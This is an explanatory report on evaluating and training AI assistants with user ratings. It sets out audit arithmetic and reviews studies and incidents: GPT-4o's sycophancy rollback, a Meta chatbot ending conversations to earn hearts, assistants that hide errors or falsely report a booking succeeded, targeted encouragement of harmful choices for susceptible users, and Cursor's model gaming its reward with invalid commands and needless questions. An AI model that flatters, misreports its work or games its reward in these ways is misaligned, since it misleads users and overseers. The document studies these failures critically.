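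These were exam questions with known answers, whereas an assistant's sessions are often harder to mark. A language model is best suited to auditing them when it can consult something outside the conversation, such as a ropeway timetable or the text of a law, and when people have checked its verdicts on sessions that satisfied users, from every version of the assistant. If the model misses the same errors as users, its verdicts will be most inflated for those sessions.

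### Asking users again later

A later rating is one the user gives after seeing the consequences. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much difference this can make, using 200 people shopping in a simulated online store. Each had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asked a chatbot about products whose features they couldn't see. They decided whether to buy, rated the chatbot, and then, if they had bought something, learned whether it met the requirement. Everyone then rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product. The study compared two chatbots that differed only in whether their training had rewarded immediate or later ratings. A language model had supplied the ratings used in training.

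| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

An evaluator with only the first row would have judged the chatbots about equal. The second row shows a large difference without any audit, because a shopper can see whether the television is 8K.

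Participants learned the outcome in the same session, so the experiment doesn't show how long to wait in ordinary use before asking users how satisfied they are. The wait should depend on when users can find out how things went. A tenant, for example, may wait a month for her landlord to reply. Where users may never find out, as with tax advice, the evaluator has to rely on audits. Waiting too long also causes problems, since people forget what the assistant contributed and other events influence how things turn out.

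To decide how long to wait before asking users if they are satisfied, a company can survey separate random groups after a day, a week and a month. A reasonable wait is the shortest one at which few people answer "I can't tell yet" and after which average satisfaction hardly changes. When the company compares two versions, it has to use the same wait for both, or it may mistake the effect of time for a difference in quality.

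Some people use an assistant for dozens of small tasks, none of which is worth a follow-up survey. *What are you optimizing for?* (2021), a paper on systems that recommend videos or posts, suggests showing people a summary of what they did over the past month, giving them time to reflect, and asking how well it matches their goals. A similar summary for an assistant might show someone that she asked it to write 40 messages to her sister, and she may judge that differently from how she judged each message.

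### Users who don't reply

People who don't answer a survey still leave sessions that someone can audit, if they have agreed to let the company read them. The evaluator should therefore treat them as a third group alongside the satisfied and the dissatisfied. Suppose only 1,500 of version A's 10,000 users reply, the same proportion as rated their chats at Alibaba, and 1,200 of them are satisfied. Audits find the usual 70% success among the satisfied and 40% among the dissatisfied, but 50% among those who didn't reply. Overall success is then

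0.12 × 70% + 0.03 × 40% + 0.85 × 50% = 52.1%

Leaving out the silent users would give 64%. Most of the audits here should go to silent users, because they account for 85% of the sessions.

This doesn't show whether the silent users were satisfied, so the evaluator still has to try to get answers from a random sample of them. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) warns that people may withhold feedback or give meaningless answers when they don't know why the company wants it. The invitation should therefore explain what the answer is for, who will read it, whether that reader will see the whole conversation, and what might change as a result.

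Users who have stopped using an assistant are harder to reach, so later ratings miss more of them than immediate ratings do. *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants* (2023) gives an example in which an assistant satisfies 60% of its users, but dissatisfied users are 30 percentage points less likely to come back. A survey of current users would find that 68% were satisfied. The evaluator should therefore sample from everyone who used the assistant in a given week, and contact them even if they have not used it since.

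### When ratings and audits disagree

The evaluator should decide what to do if satisfaction and results disagree before she sees the data. Otherwise, a company that has just spent six months building a new version will be tempted to trust whichever measure makes that version look better.

| Satisfaction | Success in audits | What may have happened | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Down | The new version makes faults that users can't see | Hold the release and read the satisfied sessions that failed |
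| Down | Up | Better work takes more effort, or the AI contradicts people more often | Ask about effort, and look for a less tiring way to get the same improvement |
| Up | No clear change | The work is easier or more pleasant, or there were too few audits | Release it only if the audits rule out a fall large enough to matter |
| No clear change | Down | Users can't judge the part that got worse | Hold the release and fix that part |

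These rules give audits priority on accuracy and other things users can't judge, but users' ratings should count for more on effort, tone and whether the work suited them. If auditors say a letter failed but the tenant is still happy with it after getting her deposit back, the evaluator should first check whether the auditors defined success too narrowly. The tenant may instead have been lucky that her landlord never noticed the letter gave the wrong deadline. One such case proves little, but if such cases are common, the definition probably needs changing.

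"No clear change" is reassuring only if the audit was large enough. Suppose the company decides in advance to accept a drop in success of at most 3 points. With 400 audits, the interval for version B runs from a drop of 17.7 points to a rise of 4.9, so the company can't rule out a much larger drop and should audit more sessions.

If the company can't wait, it can release version B to a small share of users and keep auditing. The US Food and Drug Administration does something similar with breast cancer drugs. Buyse and colleagues note that it will grant a drug accelerated approval for making tumours disappear, but requires evidence of longer-term benefit before granting full approval. The company should also set a date for its final decision, or the provisional release may become permanent by default.

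Rare but severe errors need a separate rule, because a higher average can't make up for a letter that makes a tenant lose her home. One such error in an audit is reason enough to stop and look for its cause. Even if auditors check 400 randomly chosen sessions and find no severe error, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, or 75 in every 10,000. The evaluator should therefore also search deliberately where such an error would do the most harm, such as in letters for tenants facing eviction, and keep those results out of the overall estimate.

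## Using satisfaction to train AI systems

An audit compares versions of an assistant that already exist. Many developers also use people's ratings to train the next version, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ratings need to be more reliable for training than for a comparison, because training changes the assistant in whatever way raises its ratings, whether or not its work improves.

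### How ratings become a training signal

The usual method has four steps:

1. People rate the assistant's replies, or choose the better of two.
2. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict those judgements, since training needs far more of them than people can supply.
3. The assistant writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.
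4. A penalty keeps the assistant from drifting too far from the way it wrote before.

If people chose between pairs of replies, the reward model learns a score *r* for each reply such that

P(first reply preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

A lead of one point means that 73% of people would prefer the first reply. In the standard version that Liang and colleagues set out, training then maximises the average of

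r(reply) − β · log(P_new(reply) / P_old(reply))

P_old and P_new are the probabilities that the assistant would write this reply before and after training. A reply that has become ten times as likely loses 2.3β points, so a large β keeps the assistant's behavior close to what it was before training.

Neither formula includes the result of the work. If a better answer and a compliment would each earn one point, training will favour whichever is easier to produce. A company that measures satisfaction without training on it may overrate a flattering assistant, but training on the same ratings can also make the assistant more flattering.

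### The arithmetic of optimising a rating

This is Goodhart's law again, and a small model shows how much it can cost. Suppose each possible reply has some value to the user, *v*, and a pleasing element, *p*, such as flattery or a confident tone. The user's rating is the sum of the two. Across replies, both are normally distributed with a mean of zero, *v* with a standard deviation of 1 and *p* with a standard deviation of 2, and they are independent. The expected value of a reply with rating *r* is then

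E[v | r] = r · Var(v) / (Var(v) + Var(p)) = r · 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2r

Each extra point of rating predicts 0.2 points of value and 0.8 points of pleasing. If a developer generates four replies and keeps the one with the highest rating, its rating will be 2.3 points above average, but its value will be only 0.46 points above average. Choosing the reply with the highest value would have raised value by 1.03 points.

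That is a poor return, but it is still a gain. As long as the pleasing element is independent of value and harmless, training on ratings makes the work slightly better and the manner much more pleasing. For the result to get worse, whatever pleases the user must also do harm. Suppose each point of *p* takes away *h* points of the result:

result = v − h·p

Each extra point of rating now predicts a change of (1 − 4h)/5 in the result, which is zero at h = 0.25 and a loss of 0.2 at h = 0.5. An unnecessary compliment probably harms the user less than that, but a confident tone that stops a tenant from checking her deadline could do much more harm.

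The value gained per extra point of rating can also shrink as training goes on. If the assistant has made most of the easy improvements, so that the standard deviation of *v* falls to 0.5 while that of *p* stays at 2, an extra point of rating predicts only 0.06 points of value. These numbers are invented, and real replies needn't follow a normal distribution. But the model shows why it would help a developer to know how much of the variation in ratings comes from manner, and whether that manner does harm.

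### GPT-4o in April 2025

The best-known case of this kind involved ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT used at the time. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

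The combined model did well in most of OpenAI's tests and in an A/B test, where the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The company had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' approval, and it released the model because users liked it.

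The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had recognised a problem, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably made the shift worse. OpenAI hasn't shown that the thumbs signal alone would have caused the problem, and its account contains no figures. The account does show that the A/B test could add little information, because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. If training has made a model more pleasing in ways that raise its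 thumbs-up rate, a test that counts thumbs will show an improvement.

The company said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and give more weight to what testers notice in conversation. It also committed to blocking a release over problems with behaviour, such as deception or personality, even when the A/B tests look good. It planned to let volunteers try some models before their general release.

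Three months later, OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said that the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. OpenAI also said it had "changed how we use feedback", without explaining how, and was working on measures of long-term usefulness. It treats people coming back daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits are a limited safeguard, because people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more likely to want to return to an AI that took their side.

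In its explanation of the Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, OpenAI says it intends to optimise replies for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. The Model Spec discourages sycophancy, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow the document. A customer can learn the company's aims from statements like these, but not how much weight users' ratings have in training, which the customer would need to know.

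### What happened when Meta trained on hearts

Meta published the figures missing from OpenAI's account. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot on "Love" reactions, the hearts Meta AI users can attach to replies. They argue that the paid annotators who usually supply ratings follow a company's guidelines and may not want what ordinary users want.

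Users gave hearts to about one in 1,000 replies. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of replies with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. The same rise was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. These are correlations, and people may keep using a chatbot without benefiting from it.

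The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 chatbot with 70 billion parameters, changing only the weight on hearts. Reward models trained on annotators' choices scored helpfulness and safety, which had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in all three versions. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

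| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise in the first row is small in absolute terms, at about 280 more hearts per million replies from a base of 1,000. The 95% interval for the smaller gain runs from under 1% to 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person may send many.

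The last row shows what the models learned in training. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies that contained "bye" were twice as likely as others to have received one. The version trained with the most weight on hearts began to end conversations unnecessarily. For example, it said goodbye when a user typed gibberish, and again when the user typed more. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original, which could make them less helpful to someone whose request was unclear.

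Apart from that, the most visible change was a more cheerful tone. Hearts increased most in role play, relationship support and companionship. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes gave the assistant a lower score for properly refusing a dangerous request, because few people give a heart to a refusal. Filtering the training data barely helped with refusals.

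According to the paper's summary, training raised the number of hearts while maintaining helpfulness and safety. But the paper's own scores for both fell, though helpfulness fell only slightly at the lower weight. The version that received the most hearts had the lowest helpfulness score of the three. These scores come from reward models, so they don't establish that users got worse help.

### Training on ratings from people who can't see everything

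Unlike a pointless goodbye, some flaws in an assistant's work are hidden from the user who rates it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes mathematically how training on ratings affects an AI when the raters see only part of its work. In one example, an assistant installs CUDA, a software package, while the user sees only a log. If the installation fails, the assistant can let the error message appear or hide it.

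Suppose, for illustration, that half of all attempts succeed. A success is worth 6 points to the user, and a failure with a visible error is worth −2. A failure with a hidden error is worth −4, because she loses time before she discovers it. Not trying is worth 0. On average, an assistant that shows its errors is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−2) = 2 points per attempt, and one that hides them is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−4) = 1.

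A user who finds no mention of CUDA in the log can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried. If she thinks the chance of a hidden failure is 25%, she values that log at 0.25 × (−4) = −1, which is better than the −2 of a visible error. She will rate the assistant that hides its errors at 2.5 on average and the one that shows them at 2. Hiding errors gets the assistant a higher rating whenever she thinks the chance of a hidden failure is below 50%.

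Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The assistant leads people to overestimate its work more than the best possible assistant would, and gets better ratings for it. Excessive suspicion causes a different problem, *overjustification*. Suppose a package installs silently when all goes well, and the user tends to assume the assistant skipped it. Training will then favour a long log proving the package was installed, even if the user would rather not read it. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends her whole weekly hour with her adviser on what she did last week, leaving no time to plan the next week.

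Their main theorem is that if the assistant with the best ratings isn't one that serves the user best, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with one that does. The proof assumes unlimited ratings and users who choose consistently according to what they believe happened. Real ratings are limited and less consistent, which is unlikely to reduce either problem.

The developer can do better by modelling what the user could see. In four small test cases where ordinary training led to the wrong action, training that accounted for the user's blind spots led to the right one in three, although Lang and colleagues attributed one of the three to luck. Some information can't be recovered this way. When CUDA installs successfully, the log looks the same whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, so no number of ratings can show that the user objects to the setting,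 and someone has to look at the commands instead.

### Training on later ratings

The user in that example couldn't see what the assistant had done. Users also can't see what will happen next, and Liang and colleagues addressed this second gap with the shopping chatbots described in the previous section. Their idea was to show the rater an outcome before asking for a rating. Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and letting people suffer bad ones for the sake of training would be hard to justify, so they simulated everything:

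1. A language model plays a shopper who needs a certain feature, such as 8K resolution, and asks two chatbots about three products. The chatbots know the features, but the shopper doesn't.
2. The simulated shopper decides what to buy, if anything.
3. A language model simulates the outcome, so that the shopper learns whether the product has the feature.
4. The shopper says which chatbot gave more satisfactory service.
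5. The developer trains a chatbot on about 10,000 such choices.

Training on immediate ratings left out the third step. In both cases, Llama-3.1-70B gave the ratings, and the chatbots were small Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

The third step is meant to remove the reward for exaggeration. If the shopper rates the chatbot before she knows the outcome, it can raise its rating by making her expect a good one. But the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot told her, so a false claim about 8K resolution no longer helps. Liang and colleagues point out that this holds even if the simulation is sometimes wrong, as long as its errors are unrelated to the chatbot's replies.

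They also measured how well the shopper actually did, which they call true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so the best score is 1. The table gives results with simulated shoppers for two training methods. PPO trains a reward model, which then scores new replies written by the chatbot, while DPO learns directly from the recorded choices.

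| Training of Llama-2-7B | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, later ratings | 0.41 | +0.18 |
| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, later ratings | 0.35 | +0.18 |

As training on immediate ratings went on, satisfaction rose to near-perfect levels, while utility fell until shoppers would have been better off leaving the shop. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, what pleases the shopper also harms her, since the false claim that pleases her leads her to buy the wrong television. The harm was greater with PPO, perhaps because a chatbot that keeps writing new replies has more chances to find ones that exploit the rater.

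The 200 real participants tested two chatbots, both versions of Llama-3-8B, and rated them about equally until they learned the outcome. True utility was −0.16 for the version trained on immediate ratings and 0.43 for the one trained on later ratings, so people who used the first did worse on average than if they had bought nothing.

Immediate ratings were significantly correlated with true utility for the chatbot trained on later ratings (p = 0.0005), but not for the other one (p = 0.47). The participants came from the same pool and answered the same question. What differed was the chatbot, and with it the usefulness of the rating. This is another reason to audit each new version, above all if the developer trained it on answers to the same question that evaluators ask. (With about 100 people per chatbot, the study could have missed a weak correlation.)

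The method has clear limits. A language model would have much more trouble simulating how a quarrel between sisters develops over six months than simulating a buyer who checks whether a television has 8K resolution. Real people tested only the finished chatbots, and they chose among prepared questions and read prepared replies. There is some evidence that the simulated raters resembled people, since in all ten scenarios where 30 people each compared two chatbots, the majority agreed with the language model. But ten scenarios are few, and all were about shopping.

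Later ratings also fail to penalize some dishonesty. In one conversation, a shopper wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained on later ratings said that only the $950 model did, and the shopper bought it. She then learned that it had adjustable racks, so she had every reason to be satisfied, but she didn't learn that she had paid $180 too much. Liang and colleagues also tested a version in which the rater learns about all the products, but real shoppers seldom do.

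### Users who are easily pleased

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot based on Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They did this over several rounds, each starting from the chatbot the last one produced. In one setting, the user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see the tool, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through.

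In another setting, simulated users described a temptation, such as going back to drugs. When all of them rewarded encouragement to give in, the chatbot learned to encourage them. After the share who did so was cut to 2% and the rest preferred sound advice, the chatbot learned to encourage only the 2%, whom it could recognise from their descriptions, and to give the others sound advice. One should expect this from training that rewards a reply for suiting its reader, since the same training produces the personalisation that developers want.

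Such behaviour will hardly change an average over all users. If 2% of users are affected, an audit of 100 randomly chosen conversations has a 13% chance of including none of them. In the experiments, the chatbot trained with this share of affected users scored the same as the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

Two remedies worked less well than the researchers had expected. First, the researchers mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data, up to three-quarters of the total. This did little to stop the harmful advice, but it improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests, so anyone relying on those tests would have thought the remedy had worked. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, and it stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot then began to talk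 people out of booking at all, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

All the users were simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to reward bad advice, so the experiments can't show how often real training has this effect. The models also date from 2024, although the harmful behaviour appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters too. The result is best read as a warning that an assistant may misbehave only with people who welcome it, so tests have to include such people.

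### A coding model that learns from users every few hours

Developers have continued to train on what users do. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues that Daily Dose of Data Science dates to March 2026, describes how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer. Cursor makes the code editor used in METR's first trial. The company deploys a version of the model, collects users' reactions, turns them into reward signals, retrains the model, tests it and releases it. The cycle can take as little as five hours.

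These signals reflect the result more directly than a heart does. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the trained version's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The post doesn't give the number of participants or the uncertainty in the figures. A programmer who keeps an edit has usually run it, which meets the first condition for trusting her judgement. She may still have missed a security hole.

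Even so, Composer twice learned to raise its reward without doing better work. In one case, Cursor had been throwing out examples in which Composer gave a tool an invalid command, so those examples never counted against it. Composer began to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures.

In the other case, Composer put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Suppose an edit the user keeps earns 1 point, an edit the user rejects loses 1, and a question earns 0. (Cursor doesn't publish its actual values.) An edit with a 40% chance of success then scores −0.2 on average, so asking a question scores higher, even if the request was clear. The share of replies that contained edits fell steeply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. Meta's training had reduced questions and Cursor's increased them, and neither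 change had much to do with whether users needed to be asked.

Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of cheating is harder to get away with among real users than in a simulated test, because people who are trying to get work done will notice. If the reward captures what users want, they say, then raising it leads to a better model by definition. That is correct, but someone still needs to show that the reward does capture what users want. Cursor found both problems because they showed up in data it was already monitoring. If a model habitually wrote code that broke after three months, no sign of it would appear in that data within five hours, or within the hour in which most users react to an edit.

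### Why a developer might keep the signal

Users' ratings can still be useful for training. In its account of the GPT-4o failure, OpenAI describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The assistant may have misread the request or written a program that doesn't run. An annotator who never had the user's problem could easily miss that, and the user reports it without being paid.

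When users see only part of the work, a thumbs-down is also better evidence than a thumbs-up. A user can complain after noticing a single fault, but her approval shows that the work was sound only if she could have noticed every serious one. A thumbs-down can still mislead when the assistant was right to displease her, as with the refusals that Meta's reward model scored lower. Developers should therefore find out what happened before deciding whether to train the assistant to do the opposite.

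Replacing users with paid annotators doesn't remove the problem, because annotators also see only part of the work and can be flattered. They do have one advantage, according to Williams and colleagues. The assistant usually has no information about them, so it can't adapt its flattery to them.

### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | How it helps | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Low weight on ratings | Limits what a pleasing manner can earn | Other changes in training can make the same weight count for more |
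| Ratings as an alarm only | Keeps them out of training | Faults that users don't notice |
| Later ratings | Reward replies for how things turned out | Harm that the user never discovers |
| Separate checks for sycophancy | Look for the harm directly | Behaviour that appears only with users the checks leave out |

A low weight is the easiest to apply, and the earlier arithmetic can show what it does. Suppose the result has two good parts, each with a variance of 1. One is accuracy, which a separate check measures. The other is something only the user notices, such as effort saved. Each point of the pleasing element costs half a point of the result, and the check detects that too. The developer trains on

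check + w × rating

The next table shows how much the result and the pleasing element change, on average, when training raises this combined score by one standard deviation.

| Weight on the rating (w) | Change in the result | Change in the pleasing element |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.41 | −1.41 |
| 0.2 | +1.47 | −0.88 |
| 0.5 | +1.26 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.82 | +0.82 |
| Rating only | 0 | +1.63 |

A small weight on the rating does slightly better than none, because the rating adds information about the effort saved. Above 0.5, training starts to make the assistant more pleasing at the user's expense. The danger is that the weight's effect depends on how much influence the check has. If a developer sets the weight at 0.3 and another change halves the check's influence, the weight acts like 0.6, and training goes from discouraging flattery to encouraging it. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for what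 happened to GPT-4o. A developer should therefore retest the whole combination after every change, including changes unrelated to ratings.

Meta's results suggest that a low weight slows the problem without reversing it. Even at a weight of 0.1, the share of replies with "bye" nearly tripled, although the researchers saw none of the repeated goodbyes. For future work, they propose giving a reply credit for being likely to get a heart only if it also scores high on helpfulness. A goodbye would then earn credit when the user was leaving anyway.

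A developer can avoid training on ratings by using them only as a warning, reading the conversations that users disliked and holding back versions that they dislike more. Meta's reward model looks suitable for this, because across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts. Han and colleagues recommend using it this way only alongside checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. High ratings should also not be a reason to release a version. If they are, a developer who tries twenty versions and keeps the best-liked one is again selecting for whatever pleases users, only more slowly than training would. OpenAI made this mistake when it let users' approval in an A/B test outweigh its testers' doubts.

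Later ratings are the only safeguard here that improves the signal, so they are worth collecting when users find out how things went, as with purchases, recipes and code. They are hard to use in a five-hour training cycle. They also don't help when a user has acted on a false belief that the assistant confirmed and still believes it.

The remaining safeguard is to check for harm separately, using measures that don't come from the user. Every other safeguard needs such checks in some form, since a developer can't choose a weight or interpret an alarm without them. The results of Williams and colleagues suggest that the checks should use conversations like those the assistant was trained on, including some with users who are lonely, gullible or set on a bad idea. The developer should look at those users separately instead of averaging over everyone, and should keep some of the checks out of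 training. Once an assistant has trained on a test for sycophancy, a good score may mean only that it has learned what the test detects, as happened with the chatbot that stopped lying about bookings and started to talk people out of making them.
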